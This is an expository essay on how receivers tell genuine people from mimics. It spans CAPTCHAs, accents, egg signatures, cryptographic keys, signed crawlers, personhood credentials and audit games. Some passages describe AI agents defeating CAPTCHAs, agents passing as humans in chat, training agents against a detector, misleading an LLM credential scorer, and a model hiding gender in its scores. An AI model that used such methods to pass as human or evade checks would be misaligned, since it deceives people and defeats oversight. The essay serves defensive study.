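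Adults can correct the mistake with a live selfie or an official document, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting age for that account. This spares adults from proving their age repeatedly, but a teenager who gets an older cousin to take the selfie also avoids further predictions. Australia's regulator instead recommends that platforms ask for a different, stronger check when they have reason to suspect that someone who passed the first one is under age.

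### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test websites use to keep out automated programs. It asks visitors to read distorted letters, pick out photos that contain a certain object, or fit a piece into a puzzle. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) explains that these tasks worked because the software of the time was bad at recognising complicated text in images. Passing them was therefore a sign of being human only until the software improved, and multimodal models now have little trouble with letters and photos.

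*Broken Gates* (2026) tested web-browsing AI agents against two widely used CAPTCHA systems, reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha. Agents running in the cloud often got past photo grids and easy or medium puzzles, but some hard hCaptcha puzzles still stopped them. Success depended less on how well an agent could plan than on whether its maker had added a specialised CAPTCHA solver. *Broken Gates* also cites a test in which seven multimodal models solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles in six categories, including counting objects in a cluttered picture and locating something exactly. Models have improved quickly, so these categories may not stay hard for long. Making the puzzles harder also shuts out more people.

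Bot operators have also long been able to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, at around a dollar per thousand. So even when no program could solve a CAPTCHA, it worked like a small flat fee and hindered only people who needed accounts in bulk.

### People and software in the same group chat

Conversation seems a more demanding test of being human. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into 471 groups of three for ten-minute text discussions. Many groups included one or two AI agents with ordinary first names, and nobody warned the participants. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure.

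Across 1,572 judgments, people labelled 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans as AI. The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, so labelling a teammate as AI was almost no evidence that the teammate was one, and the difference could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did no better.

A statistical model that used the text and timing of the same chats had an AUROC of 0.983. In groups with exactly one AI agent, it correctly identified the agent 95% of the time, and it did just as well without the timing.

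People did badly partly because they misread the cues. They tended to take chatty language as a sign of a human, but the AI agents were chattier than the humans. Yan and colleagues had instructed the agents to write casually, with contractions and occasional imperfections, and the agents seem to have overdone it. Participants also tended to suspect that teammates who replied quickly were AI, although across all the groups the agents tended to reply more slowly than the humans.

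The comparison favoured the software, which had been trained on labelled chats in which the same kinds of agent did the same tasks. For the 95% figure, it only had to choose one teammate out of three. The participants had one conversation, no practice and no reason to be suspicious. The study therefore shows that the chats contained enough information to identify the agents, but not that software would beat people trained for the task or that it would recognise a different agent.

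A platform could still use such software to find agents that its users miss. An AUROC of 0.983 means, by the bound given earlier, that the total variation distance between these agents and people was at least 0.82. But that distance describes only these agents, which had written instructions and no training in how to pass as human. The software relied on cues such as word choice and tone, which are very easy to change. A developer with access to the software could use it to score an agent's messages, then train the agent to write the ones that looked most human.

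Yan and colleagues did not test how long the software's advantage would survive such training. The early spam filter missed every spam message once spammers padded them with innocent words, which suggests the advantage may not last. For chat agents, it would probably last only until a developer could get enough of the software's classifications to train on, which might take days or weeks. A platform can delay this by keeping the software private and by waiting before it removes an account, so that the developer can't tell which messages gave the agent away. It can also retrain the software, but each round is harder if the agents have become more like people.

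## Choosing cues that resist faking

Generative models can copy a face, a voice or a writing style because they have learned from many examples. A cue is harder to fake when the mimic needs more than examples, such as the right body, knowledge of one particular person, a secret key, years of records or someone to vouch for them. A determined mimic can sometimes get each of these, so a designer needs to know how, and also what burden the cue puts on honest people.

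### Bodies and accents

A red deer stag's roar is an index of its size, because a longer throat produces deeper resonances. Stags exaggerate their size by pulling the larynx down when they roar, but it can't go lower than the breastbone, so a small stag still can't sound like the largest. Since all stags do this, their roars still rank them by size in much the same order, just as a score stays informative when everyone is equally good at gaming it.

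An accent is a weaker constraint. People who grew up with it speak it without effort, while an adult outsider usually needs long practice to copy it well, and Cronk thought that outsiders hardly ever succeed. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman, Crema and colleagues, 2024) tested how well listeners detect imitations of seven accents from Britain and Ireland, including those of Belfast, Glasgow and Essex. The researchers recorded speakers of each accent, asked speakers of the other accents to imitate it, and selected the imitations they judged most convincing. Listeners heard single sentences, about two seconds long on average, and judged whether each speaker was faking.

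About 62% of the 12,290 answers were correct, where guessing would give 50%. In the larger of the two rounds, the researchers estimated that listeners who spoke the accent themselves had a 65% to 76% chance of answering correctly, compared with 57% to 66% for people who spoke none of the seven accents. In a follow-up, Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Listeners with one of the accents did about as well as before (64% to 71%), but the others managed only 50% to 57%, close to guessing.

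If listeners make mistakes equally often on real and fake recordings, 62% accuracy gives their verdict of "genuine" a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. At 70% accuracy, the ratio would be 2.3. This is weak evidence compared with the ratio of 9 in the running example, and much weaker than Cronk's remark suggests. But the mimics in these experiments only had to read out one short sentence. In a conversation they would also have to keep up the accent and choose local words, and a listener could ask about local streets, as the Belfast taxi drivers did. On the other hand, the mimics were volunteers with two tries at each sentence, whereas an infiltrator might practise for months.

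Both studies suggest that the receiver matters as much as the cue. People from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow did well on their own accents, whereas speakers of received pronunciation, the standard British accent, did little better on theirs than outsiders did. Goodman and Foley think people in some cities have learned to listen more carefully because of local history. The groups were small, with 28 listeners from Belfast in the follow-up, so the ranking of cities is less certain than the overall advantage of local listeners. An organisation that relies on accents should use local listeners.

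Accent conversion software removes most of this protection on the phone. It changes a speaker's accent while keeping the words, and call centres already use it to soften their workers' accents during live calls. An outsider can use it instead of practising for months. The experiments tested only human imitators, so they didn't measure how well local listeners detect converted speech. In person, with no device between speaker and listener, accents are still hard to fake, as faces are.

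Even requiring a real accent excludes some people who belong. Someone who moved to Glasgow at 12 may belong there by any reasonable standard and still not have a local accent.

### Why a cuckoo cannot match every egg

An accent marks a group, so a mimic who has learned it can pass as any member. Some birds have evolved marks that identify an individual. Cuckoos and other brood parasites lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many have evolved eggs that look like the host's. In response, some host species have evolved eggs that vary greatly in colour and pattern from one female to another, though each female lays the same type all her life. Biologists call these patterns *signatures*.

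The African cuckoo, a parasite of the fork-tailed drongo in southern Africa, lays eggs that on average look almost identical to the drongo's. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that a statistical test could tell the two species' eggs apart only about two thirds of the time. They then swapped eggs between drongo nests in Zambia 114 times and recorded which ones the drongos threw out. No single feature explained the choices well. The best predictor of rejection was how much the new egg differed from the drongo's own across all pattern features together.

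In a simulation based on these results, drongos rejected 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs laid in randomly chosen nests. When every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the drongos rejected only 35.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation used just 28 cuckoo eggs, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

Variety works because each female drongo compares an egg with her own eggs, not with a typical drongo egg. Suppose eggs vary in one feature along a bell curve, and each female accepts any egg within half a standard deviation of her own. A parasite that lays the average egg will pass in 38% of nests. If eggs vary in five unrelated features and a foreign egg has to be close enough on each, it will pass in 0.38⁵ of nests, or less than 1%. If the parasite's eggs vary as much as the host's, they will pass in only about 0.2%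 of nests, because two random eggs tend to differ from each other more than either differs from the average. A classifier loses this advantage if it compares everyone with the typical genuine person.

Hosts can also defend themselves by noticing smaller differences between their own eggs and a parasite's. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compares two hosts of another parasite, the cuckoo finch. The tawny-flanked prinia lays highly varied eggs but notices only large differences, while the red-faced cisticola lays less varied eggs and notices small ones. In simulations based on field experiments, both rejected about half of the parasite's eggs (49% and 52%). A bird that looks for small differences risks throwing out a slightly odd egg of her own, and the unusual colours that come with varied eggs may be worse camouflage or give less protection from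 the sun.

Stricter checking normally means more false rejections, but this trade-off can be weaker when cues fall into distinct types. Zitting cisticolas lay about six types of egg, such as blue with pale blotches or white with dark speckles. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that these birds accept 15% of parasitic eggs, compared with 35% for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. The cisticolas also made the fewest mistakes with their own eggs, rejecting one across 90 experiments. A female's eggs nearly always belong to one type, so she can ignore small differences within it and still reject almost everything outside it. If the six types were equally common, a random egg would match hers one time in six, or 17%, close to the estimated 15%.

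A cue that a mimic fails to copy helps only if the classifier uses it. Prinia eggs have fine scribbles that the eggs of the parasitic cuckoo finch lack, yet *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports that painting scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs did not change how often prinias rejected them.

The equivalent for people is to compare someone's behaviour with their own past. A bank can check whether a payment fits the customer's habits, which an impostor who knows only how customers behave on average will often fail to match. The cue needs to vary a lot between people and little within one person, a combination that *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* describes as the best for birds. Honest people may fail the check after they travel, fall ill or buy a new phone, because they no longer resemble their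 record. The method also can't help with strangers, who have no record.

A cuckoo can't change its egg to match a particular nest, but a person can study one victim and copy that victim's signature, as in voice cloning. Individual signatures therefore protect well against mimics who attack thousands of people at once, but poorly against a mimic who has picked a target. To stop a targeted attack, the signature has to be hidden from the attacker.

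### Secrets that never leave the device

Using a password reveals it, so anyone who overhears it or captures it with a fake login page can use it later. *Challenge and response*, which can be done with digital signatures, lets someone prove that they hold a secret without revealing it.

1. The person's device creates two linked numbers, a *private key* that never leaves the device and a *public key* that anyone may see. The receiver checks who the person is and stores the public key next to their name.
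2. When the person returns, the receiver sends a *challenge*, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The device combines the challenge with the private key to calculate a signature, and sends it back.
4. The receiver uses the public key to check that the signature fits this challenge. Only the private key could have produced it, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

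Copying past messages fails because each signature fits only one challenge. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible challenges if each is 128 bits long, so an eavesdropper who had recorded a billion exchanges would have about 3 chances in 10³⁰ of having seen the next one. More examples or a better generative model would help an attacker imitate faces, voices and prose, but they make no practical difference against a secret.

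A mimic can still *relay* the exchange by asking to log in as the victim, forwarding the challenge to the victim's device and passing back its answer. Thieves steal cars this way by extending the radio link between a car in the drive and a key in the house. Receivers have two main defences. A passkey, a form of digital signature that many websites now use for login, signs the website's address along with the challenge, so an answer given to a look-alike site fails at the real one. When the holder is supposed to be nearby, the receiver can also time the reply. A radio signal travels 150 metres and back in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives a microsecond late has come from up to 150 metres further away. Military systems that identify approaching aircraft by sending them challenges also have to guard against relays.

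Neither defence stops a thief who has the device and can unlock it, malicious software running on it, or a holder who cooperates with the attacker. A correct answer to a cryptographic challenge proves only that someone with access to the key took part. The laptops that Christina Chapman kept running in Arizona could have passed any number of these challenges, because she wanted them to.

Genuine users need a suitable device and a way to regain access if they lose it. The recovery process often determines the real cost of faking. A mimic who would have to spend 5,000 to steal a key but only 50 to persuade a call centre to reset the account will choose the reset.

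### Web crawlers that sign their requests

Websites are now identifying crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, by a secret instead of a self-declared name. A crawler normally states its name in each request, and many sites let Google's crawler visit freely because they want to appear in Google's search results. Rijo (2026), in *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*, quotes Illyes, who worked on Google's crawlers for years, as saying that he could set up an impostor in "probably 30 seconds". For now, the best check is whether a request comes from an internet address that Google has published as its own. But many crawlers are hard to identify by address because they run on rented cloud computers whose addresses belong to someone else.

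*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes a way for websites to verify who operates a crawler. The operator publishes a public key at a fixed web address. The crawler signs each request and includes that address, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature. An impostor can include the address of Google's key but can't produce a signature that matches it.

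The basic version has no challenge, which would add an extra exchange of messages. Each signature has an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Until it expires, anyone who sees a signed request can reuse the signature on the same site, and can request any page if the signature covers only the site's name. Crawlers can limit this by signing the page address too, and for more certainty a site can require a fresh signature that covers a number the site chooses. Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because even after the operator removes a key from the published list, websites that have saved a copy of the list will accept the key until they next refresh it.

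A valid signature lets a site recognise a crawler it has dealt with before and treat it according to its record. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the crawler or whether the crawler is benign. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new web address and start again.

A missing signature proves nothing either, at least until most honest crawlers sign. Google signs only some of its agents' requests. As Rijo reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026), Meta began signing around 12 October, and few of its requests are signed yet. Blocking all unsigned requests would therefore shut out much of the real traffic from both companies.

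When AI agents browse for people, one company's signature may cover millions of users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes websites that can identify the agent but not the person using it. Blocking the agent to stop one abusive user also blocks everyone else who uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a scrambled user number can partly solve this by letting a site act against a single account without learning whose it is.

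### Records that take years to build

Continuity lets a history build up, which is hard to fake because no software can make an account opened today five years old by tomorrow. Other people also partly control the best histories. In GIJN's *With the Proliferation of Fake Profiles, Old School Vetting Signals Don’t Work*, the web researcher Mike Caulfield advises against trying to interpret easily faked signals such as a profile photo or a CV, and recommends signs that come from the web's network of connections. A supposed expert can write their own biography in a minute, but would find it harder to arrange years of mentions by established organisations.

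Genuine people with a history can show it easily, but relying on track records puts newcomers at a heavy disadvantage, as on Freelancer.com, where reviews gained influence as cover letters lost it. A record also deters cheating, partly because a cheater risks losing the future income it brings. Suppose two sellers have the same five-year record, and good reviews earn each of them an extra 10 a month. A seller who expects to trade for another two years puts 240 at risk by cheating a customer, so a fraud worth 100 would be a mistake. A seller who means to retire in three months risks only 30, so the same fraud is profitable. The length of a history is therefore better evidence of past conduct than of how the seller will behave in the next transaction.

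The most direct way to fake a history is to buy one. An account's age and reviews pass to whoever holds the login, so faking them costs whatever the account sells for. If a record takes five years and 60 in fees to build but retired users will sell theirs for 15, faking it costs 15. Those users have little reason to hold out for more, because they no longer have any use for the record. Thieves may sell for even less, since they take over dormant accounts without paying for them.

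Mimics can also open thousands of accounts today, have a language model post harmlessly from each, and use them in three years. An age requirement then delays the attack without adding much to its cost. A site can avoid giving mimics time to prepare by setting the cut-off date in the past. If it announces in December that only accounts opened before January of that year qualify, mimics who haven't already prepared will have to buy or steal qualifying accounts.

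A site can make bought accounts less useful by asking for fresh proof of identity when the device, payment details and behaviour all change at once. It can also give more weight to recent conduct and limit each transaction on an account to less than its holder would lose by cheating. All three measures inconvenience honest users who move house or whose business suddenly grows.

### Vouching

A newcomer without a record can still present a *credential*, a statement about them that a third party issues and that the receiver can check without trusting the holder. A nursing board might sign a statement that whoever holds a certain key is a registered nurse. The nurse shows the statement and uses the key to answer a challenge, and the receiver needs only the board's public key to check both. By contrast, anyone can copy a licence number from the register and type it in.

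The mimic now has to deceive, bribe or steal from the issuer or a holder. If there are several issuers, the faking cost is the cost of getting past the weakest one. For example, if a site accepts ten nursing boards, and nine would cost 500 each to deceive but the tenth only 20, the faking cost is 20.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that shows that its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer might give one to everybody with a tax number, or require people to appear in person. The definition requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the holder's activities on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their data.

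A system can meet the second condition and still stop someone from signing up twice. Usually, the holder's device combines its secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. The same site always gets the same pseudonym, so it can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned, while two sites get pseudonyms with no visible connection. The device then uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything more, to prove to the site that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym.

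Requiring a different person's credential for each account limits mass abuse more than individual fraud. Ten thousand fake accounts behind a CAPTCHA cost about $10 at the going rate of a dollar per thousand. If people will rent out their credentials for $5 each, the same accounts cost $50,000. Like any flat fee, that would stop most spam but not someone who needs a single account to defraud a pensioner, who can use their own credential and pay nothing.

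*Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a design that openly accepts these limits and uses government identity records stored in a phone wallet. A person may give their verified access to a program, but the program gets only the few identities per site that the person could have used. The design also doesn't prevent people from renting out their access, but each renter gets only that same small number of identities for a fixed period.

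*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes other systems that rely on tests or vouching. Idena, a blockchain network, gives its members a Turing test, while BrightID and Proof of Humanity have existing members vouch for new ones. Idena's method depends on software failing the test, but software can now pass many CAPTCHAs. Vouching fails if a few real members are willing to vouch for fake people for money, since each fake person they admit may then vouch for others.

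### Credentials that a language model infers

Most issuers certify simple facts such as a date of birth. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega et al., 2026) extends credentials to matters of judgment, such as whether someone knows enough about coffee machines to review them. A program runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator should not be able to see inside. With the person's permission, it logs in to their accounts and fetches data such as their purchase history. A language model reads the data and answers a fixed question, and the hardware signs the answer. The receiver learns the answer and which sites the data came from, but doesn't see the purchases.

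The person can't forge the record, because the program fetches it directly from the shop, but they can still change it by buying things. Purchases are only a cue for expertise, so someone without expertise can still imitate an expert through the purchase data that the model uses.

Breckenridge and colleagues measured what this costs, using real Amazon histories of 20 purchases, which totaled $550 on average. A small open model scored each person's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10. Expertise has no official measure, so they compared the model's score with those of three leading models and measured its distance from the nearest one. The attacker searched for extra purchases that would mislead the model most without adding to the buyer's expertise, such as non-electronic items with technical words in their names.

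| Spent on misleading purchases | Average error in the score | Extra error per $10 of added spending |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.45 | |
| $20 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| $100 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Authenticating the data helps, because an attacker who could write anything into the record could move the score as far as they liked for free. But $20 is a low price for a credential that could lead to paid reviews. The first purchases cause most of the damage, and a buyer who can return the goods may get the $20 back.

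These figures could be too high or too low. The search was simple, and a better one might do more harm, but a stronger model might be harder to mislead. The attack also pushed scores away from the right answer rather than specifically upwards, so it doesn't show exactly what a flattering score would cost. As one remedy, Breckenridge and colleagues suggest ignoring recent purchases, which would force mimics to plan ahead. This combines vouching with history, and it would probably deter people who decide to cheat at the last minute more than those who cheat for a living.

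### Intent can change after issue

Most of these cues establish who someone is, what status they have or what they have done, but the receiver often wants to know what they will do next. A credential is at best accurate on the day of issue, and its holder may later lose their job, run into debt or receive a threat. Issuers can handle changes of status by revoking credentials or letting them expire quickly, so a nurse who loses their licence soon loses access too. But issuers can't revoke a credential in response to a change of intent that nobody has noticed.

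If 1 in 1,000 licensed chemists would misuse a restricted tool, then 1 in 1,000 of the people who pass a perfect licence check will misuse it. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one of them could do. AI companies face this question when they give verified professionals access to dangerous capabilities.

A credential can still influence intent by making people easier to punish. In the separating condition, it raises *D*, the penalty a mimic expects, because a named holder has a licence and a reputation to lose. Credentials designed for privacy lose much of this deterrent effect, because a site that knows only a pseudonym can usually do no more than ban it. A designer has to choose how much deterrence to give up for privacy, and the choice should probably differ between a discussion forum and a supplier of toxic chemicals.

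The other response is to limit what any holder can do at once. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organisations whose customers send AI agents, recommends checking the operator's signature and the customer's permission, then applying the organisation's own limits whatever the checks show. These limits include capping spending and asking the customer again before anything irreversible. They are needed because a hijacked agent still carries a valid signature but won't stay within the permission it was given.

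### Privacy, exclusion and power

*Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design excludes people who live outside the countries that issue the identity record or who lack a suitable device. Adler and colleagues reply that several issuers could work side by side, some using government documents and others social ties or biometrics, so that people could choose. This would reach more people, but each new issuer also gives everyone a chance at another credential, which loosens the limit on credentials per person that makes them useful. If five issuers don't share records, one person could hold five credentials.

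A second objection is that people will speak less freely if they suspect someone can trace them. Unlinkable pseudonyms are a strong technical answer, since they protect users even when the issuer and the sites conspire. But users can't easily check that a system works as its designers say, and the protection ends if a site also asks for a phone number. Credentials inferred from private data can also leak information about the user. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a scoring model to encode the user's gender in the last digit of the score. When the scores had to stay within five points out of 100 of the honest ones, an observer could recover gender 55% to 65% of the time, little better than chance. Without that limit, the observer could recover it almost every time.

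Adler and colleagues also argue that refusing such credentials may not preserve anonymity, because if AI-driven deception overwhelms ordinary defences, institutions may tie everything people do online to their legal names. This argument seems fair for banks and public services, which already ask for identification. It is less convincing for sites that ask for nothing today, because a cheap and private check gives them a reason to start asking.

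The third concern is the issuer's power. A state that can revoke an identity record can cut a person off from every site that requires it, and *Clear Human Web* notes that no single platform has comparable power. In its design, the person keeps some access until their current tokens run out, but this only delays the harm. Having several issuers is again the better solution, provided sites accept more than one. These choices are becoming urgent in the United States, where Congress, the Treasury and NIST are all moving towards cryptographic identity, according to *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026).

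### The families compared

| Family | Why it is hard to fake | Cost to honest people | How mimics beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constraint, such as an accent | Needs a certain body or long practice | None for most, but excludes members who look or sound different | Software between the mimic and the receiver; long training |
| Individual signature | Must match one person, not the average | Needs an earlier record; false alarms when people change | Studying and copying a chosen victim |
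| Secret key | Old answers don't fit new challenges | Needs a device and a way to recover access | Relay, theft, rental, or the recovery process |
| History | Nobody can start a record in the past | None for the established, heavy for newcomers | Buying or stealing old accounts; preparing accounts early; cheating just before leaving |
| Third-party credential | The mimic must get past the issuer | Paperwork, loss of privacy, exclusion, dependence on the issuer | The weakest issuer; renting from a real holder |
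| Credential inferred from records | The data come straight from the source | Access to private records; possible leaks | Real purchases or other actions that mislead the model |

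## How often to check, and what to punish

Mimics with enough resources can fake any kind of cue, so receivers also have to decide how many of the people who show a cue to check further. Belfast taxi drivers, for example, questioned suspicious passengers about local streets. Checks take time and annoy genuine people, and they achieve little if nobody is faking. But the number of people who fake depends on how often receivers check.

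### When a check pays for itself

Fearon compares the problem to poker, with the mimic bluffing and the receiver deciding whether to call. When a person shows the cue, the receiver can accept them or investigate. The receiver loses *d* by investigating and *l* by accepting a mimic. An investigation always clears genuine people, and it clears a mimic with probability *p*.

Suppose a share *s* of the people who show the cue are mimics. A check then saves *s*(1 − *p*)*l* on average, so it is worth making if that exceeds *d*. The share at which checking starts to pay is

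*β\** = *d* / (*l*(1 − *p*))

The service in the running example has 9,000 genuine professionals and 1,000 unqualified people. We now assume that every professional shows the cue at no cost. If a check costs 2, a missed mimic costs 50, and 20% of checked mimics pass, *β\** is 2/(50 × 0.8), or 5%.

The service can't observe the share of mimics directly, because successful mimics leave no trace, but it can count how many of its checks catch one. A check is worthwhile if its chance of catching a mimic is above *d*/*l*, here 4%. The service can apply this version of the rule without knowing *p*, but it still needs an estimate of *p* to work out how many mimics it has missed. Fearon thinks receivers may overestimate their ability to detect mimics and therefore check too little.

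### How many people try

Suppose a mimic gains 10 by passing and loses 5 if caught, and the effort of faking is equivalent to a loss of between 0 and 10, spread evenly among the unqualified.

If a missed mimic cost the service less than 25, *β\** would be above 10%. Even if all 1,000 unqualified people tried, they would make up only 10% of those who show the cue, so the service would never check, and all 1,000 would try and pass.

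At the other extreme, the service checks everyone, which makes sense only if enough unqualified people would fake the cue even when certain to be checked. With the original numbers nobody would, because a mimic would expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, even before the cost of faking. But if half of checked mimics passed and each missed one caused a loss of 200, a quarter of the unqualified would still try. They would make up 2.7% of those who show the cue, which is more than the new *β\** of 2%, so checking everyone would be worthwhile.

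With a *β\** of 5%, the service checks only some people. If mimics made up less than 5% of those who show the cue, the service would save money by checking less, and more people would try to fake it. Above 5%, it would check more, and fewer would try. The share of mimics therefore settles at 5%. Since the 9,000 professionals are the other 95%, there are 474 mimics, or 47% of the unqualified. These are the people who can fake the cue for less than 4.74.

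The service has to check just often enough that someone whose cost of faking is 4.74 breaks even. A mimic who isn't checked gains 10. A check has an 80% chance of catching the mimic, who then loses that 10 and incurs a penalty of 5, so a check reduces the expected gain by 12. If the service checks a share *g* of applicants, the mimic's expected gain is 10 − 12*g*. This equals 4.74 when *g* is about 44%.

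| Situation | Unqualified who try | Applicants checked | Number of checks | Mimics who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 47% | 44% | 4,155 | 308 |
| A missed mimic costs 100 | 23% | 64% | 5,917 | 112 |
| Faking costs 0 to 1 | 47% | 79% | 7,521 | 173 |
| Faking costs 0 to 1, checks stay at 44% | 100% | 44% | 4,386 | 649 |

When the loss from a missed mimic is 100 instead of 50, *β\** halves and attempts fall to 23%, even though only the number of checks has changed for the mimics. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only what the other side does. It applies while the service checks some people but not all.

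By the same logic, harsher penalties would not reduce attempts. If the penalty rose from 5 to 15, 47% of the unqualified would still try, but the service would cut its checks to 26%, so 374 mimics would pass instead of 308.

This last prediction has done badly in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In fact both fell, and theft seemed to respond more strongly than inspection. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) also found fines effective in a similar experiment. A designer can therefore expect penalties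 to deter some people directly, and Fearon's figures are better used to judge whether to check more or less than to set an exact rate.

### Cheap faking and the checking workload

Suppose new software cuts faking costs to between 0 and 1. The share of mimics at which checking becomes worthwhile is still 5%, because it depends only on the service's own costs. Once the service has adjusted, 47% of the unqualified still try and 4% of checks still catch someone, but the service has to check 79% of applicants to keep attempts at that level. An organisation that tracked only attempts or the success rate of its checks would see no change, even though its checking work had risen by 81%.

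If the service can't do the extra work and keeps checking 44%, all the unqualified people try, and the number who pass more than doubles, from 308 to 649. Lower faking costs therefore create more checking work at first, and let more mimics through when the checkers run out of time. A bigger pool of potential mimics has a similar effect. With 2,000 unqualified people and the original faking costs, there would still be 474 attempts, but the service would have to check 64% of applicants.

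The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program built into phones, cars and games consoles, have had this problem with reports of security flaws. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, finding something to report used to take a lot of effort. By early 2026, people could ask a language model to find a flaw and make it sound serious. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. One report included convincing technical output about a function that did not exist in curl.

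AI can also help mimics pass the check itself. Suppose that faking costs between 0 and 1 and half of checked mimics pass. A mimic certain to face a check now expects to gain 2.5 before the cost of faking, so all the unqualified try. They make up 10% of applicants, which is above *β\** (8%), so the service checks everyone. It makes 10,000 checks and still lets in 500 mimics. At that point, a better check would help more than additional checks.

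### Committing to a rate

So far the service has decided case by case whether to check. It can do better by committing to a rate in advance, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls inspector leadership. With the original numbers, deciding case by case costs the service about 23,700 in checks and missed mimics. If it promised to check everyone, nobody would try to mimic, and checking the 9,000 professionals would cost 18,000. Promising to check five in six would cost only 15,000 and would still deter everybody, since a mimic's expected gain would be 10 − 12 × 5/6 = 0.

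A successful policy looks wasteful. Once nobody tries to cheat, the checks catch no one, and a manager who applies the 4% rule will want to cut them. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) makes the same point about a regulator that expects every report to be true and so has no reason to pay for an audit afterwards. Some institutions can commit themselves to checking anyway. Fearon's example is the US Congress, which can fund airport security and legally require it to screen all passengers. A government can't easily make shop assistants ask every young customer for proof of age, but a shop can adopt a rule of checking everyone. This also makes the request less insulting, because it no longer implies that a particular customer is lying.

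Lapses are more dangerous when faking costs less. If the service let its rate slip from 83% to 75%, a tenth of the unqualified would start trying to fake if faking costs were between 0 and 10, and all of them would if costs were between 0 and 1.

An audit policy doesn't have to react to every change in the mix of claims. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied an agency that pays benefits and can audit claims, and assumed that claimants would settle on whichever stable pattern of lying hurt the agency most. They proved that a policy that responds to the current mix of claims does no better than fixed audit rates, under assumptions including that no single claimant can affect the mix.

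A promise also deters only people who know about it. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for charity, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. Higher penalties made people less likely to take the money. When participants rather than a computer set the penalty, higher penalties also went with more detection, but on average the potential takers did not expect this. A designer who raises both penalties and the rate of checking should therefore announce both.

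### An audit rate for each cue

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the strategic classification model, in which the designer could otherwise change only the weights and the pass mark. The designer publishes a rule and, for each cue that people can fake, a probability that an audit will catch the fake. They study which claims to audit, whereas earlier work, including *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), was mostly about which people to audit.

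Their main example is a loan applicant who falls just short of the pass mark and can reach it in four ways. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so a caught faker ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. The expected cost of a fake is therefore its direct cost plus twice the chance of detection.

| Way to reach the mark | Direct cost | Expected cost at 5% detection | Expected cost at 40% detection |
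|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An applicant who overstates their assets when 5% of applications are checked earns the credential instead when 40% are checked. Two institutions with identical scoring rules could therefore see different behaviour if they check at different rates, and neither could tell from the rule alone whether a cue is easy to game.

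In general, let *a* be the chance that an audit catches a fake, and let *Δ* be the difference between being accepted and being caught. Let *R* be the *rent*, which is what a person gains by faking instead of taking their best honest option. An audit deters the fake when

*aΔ* ≥ *R*

Overstating assets saves the applicant 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough to deter it. Overstating income saves 0.3, so 15% is enough. The 40% in the example is more than necessary. If the applicant had no honest way to reach the mark, *R* for assets would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Deterring the fake would then take the full 40%, and the applicant would give up rather than improve.

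The same condition applies to Fearon's service. Its most capable mimics can fake the cue for free, so *R* is 10, and *Δ* is 15. The service needs to catch two thirds of mimics. A check catches a mimic 80% of the time, so the service has to check five applicants in six.

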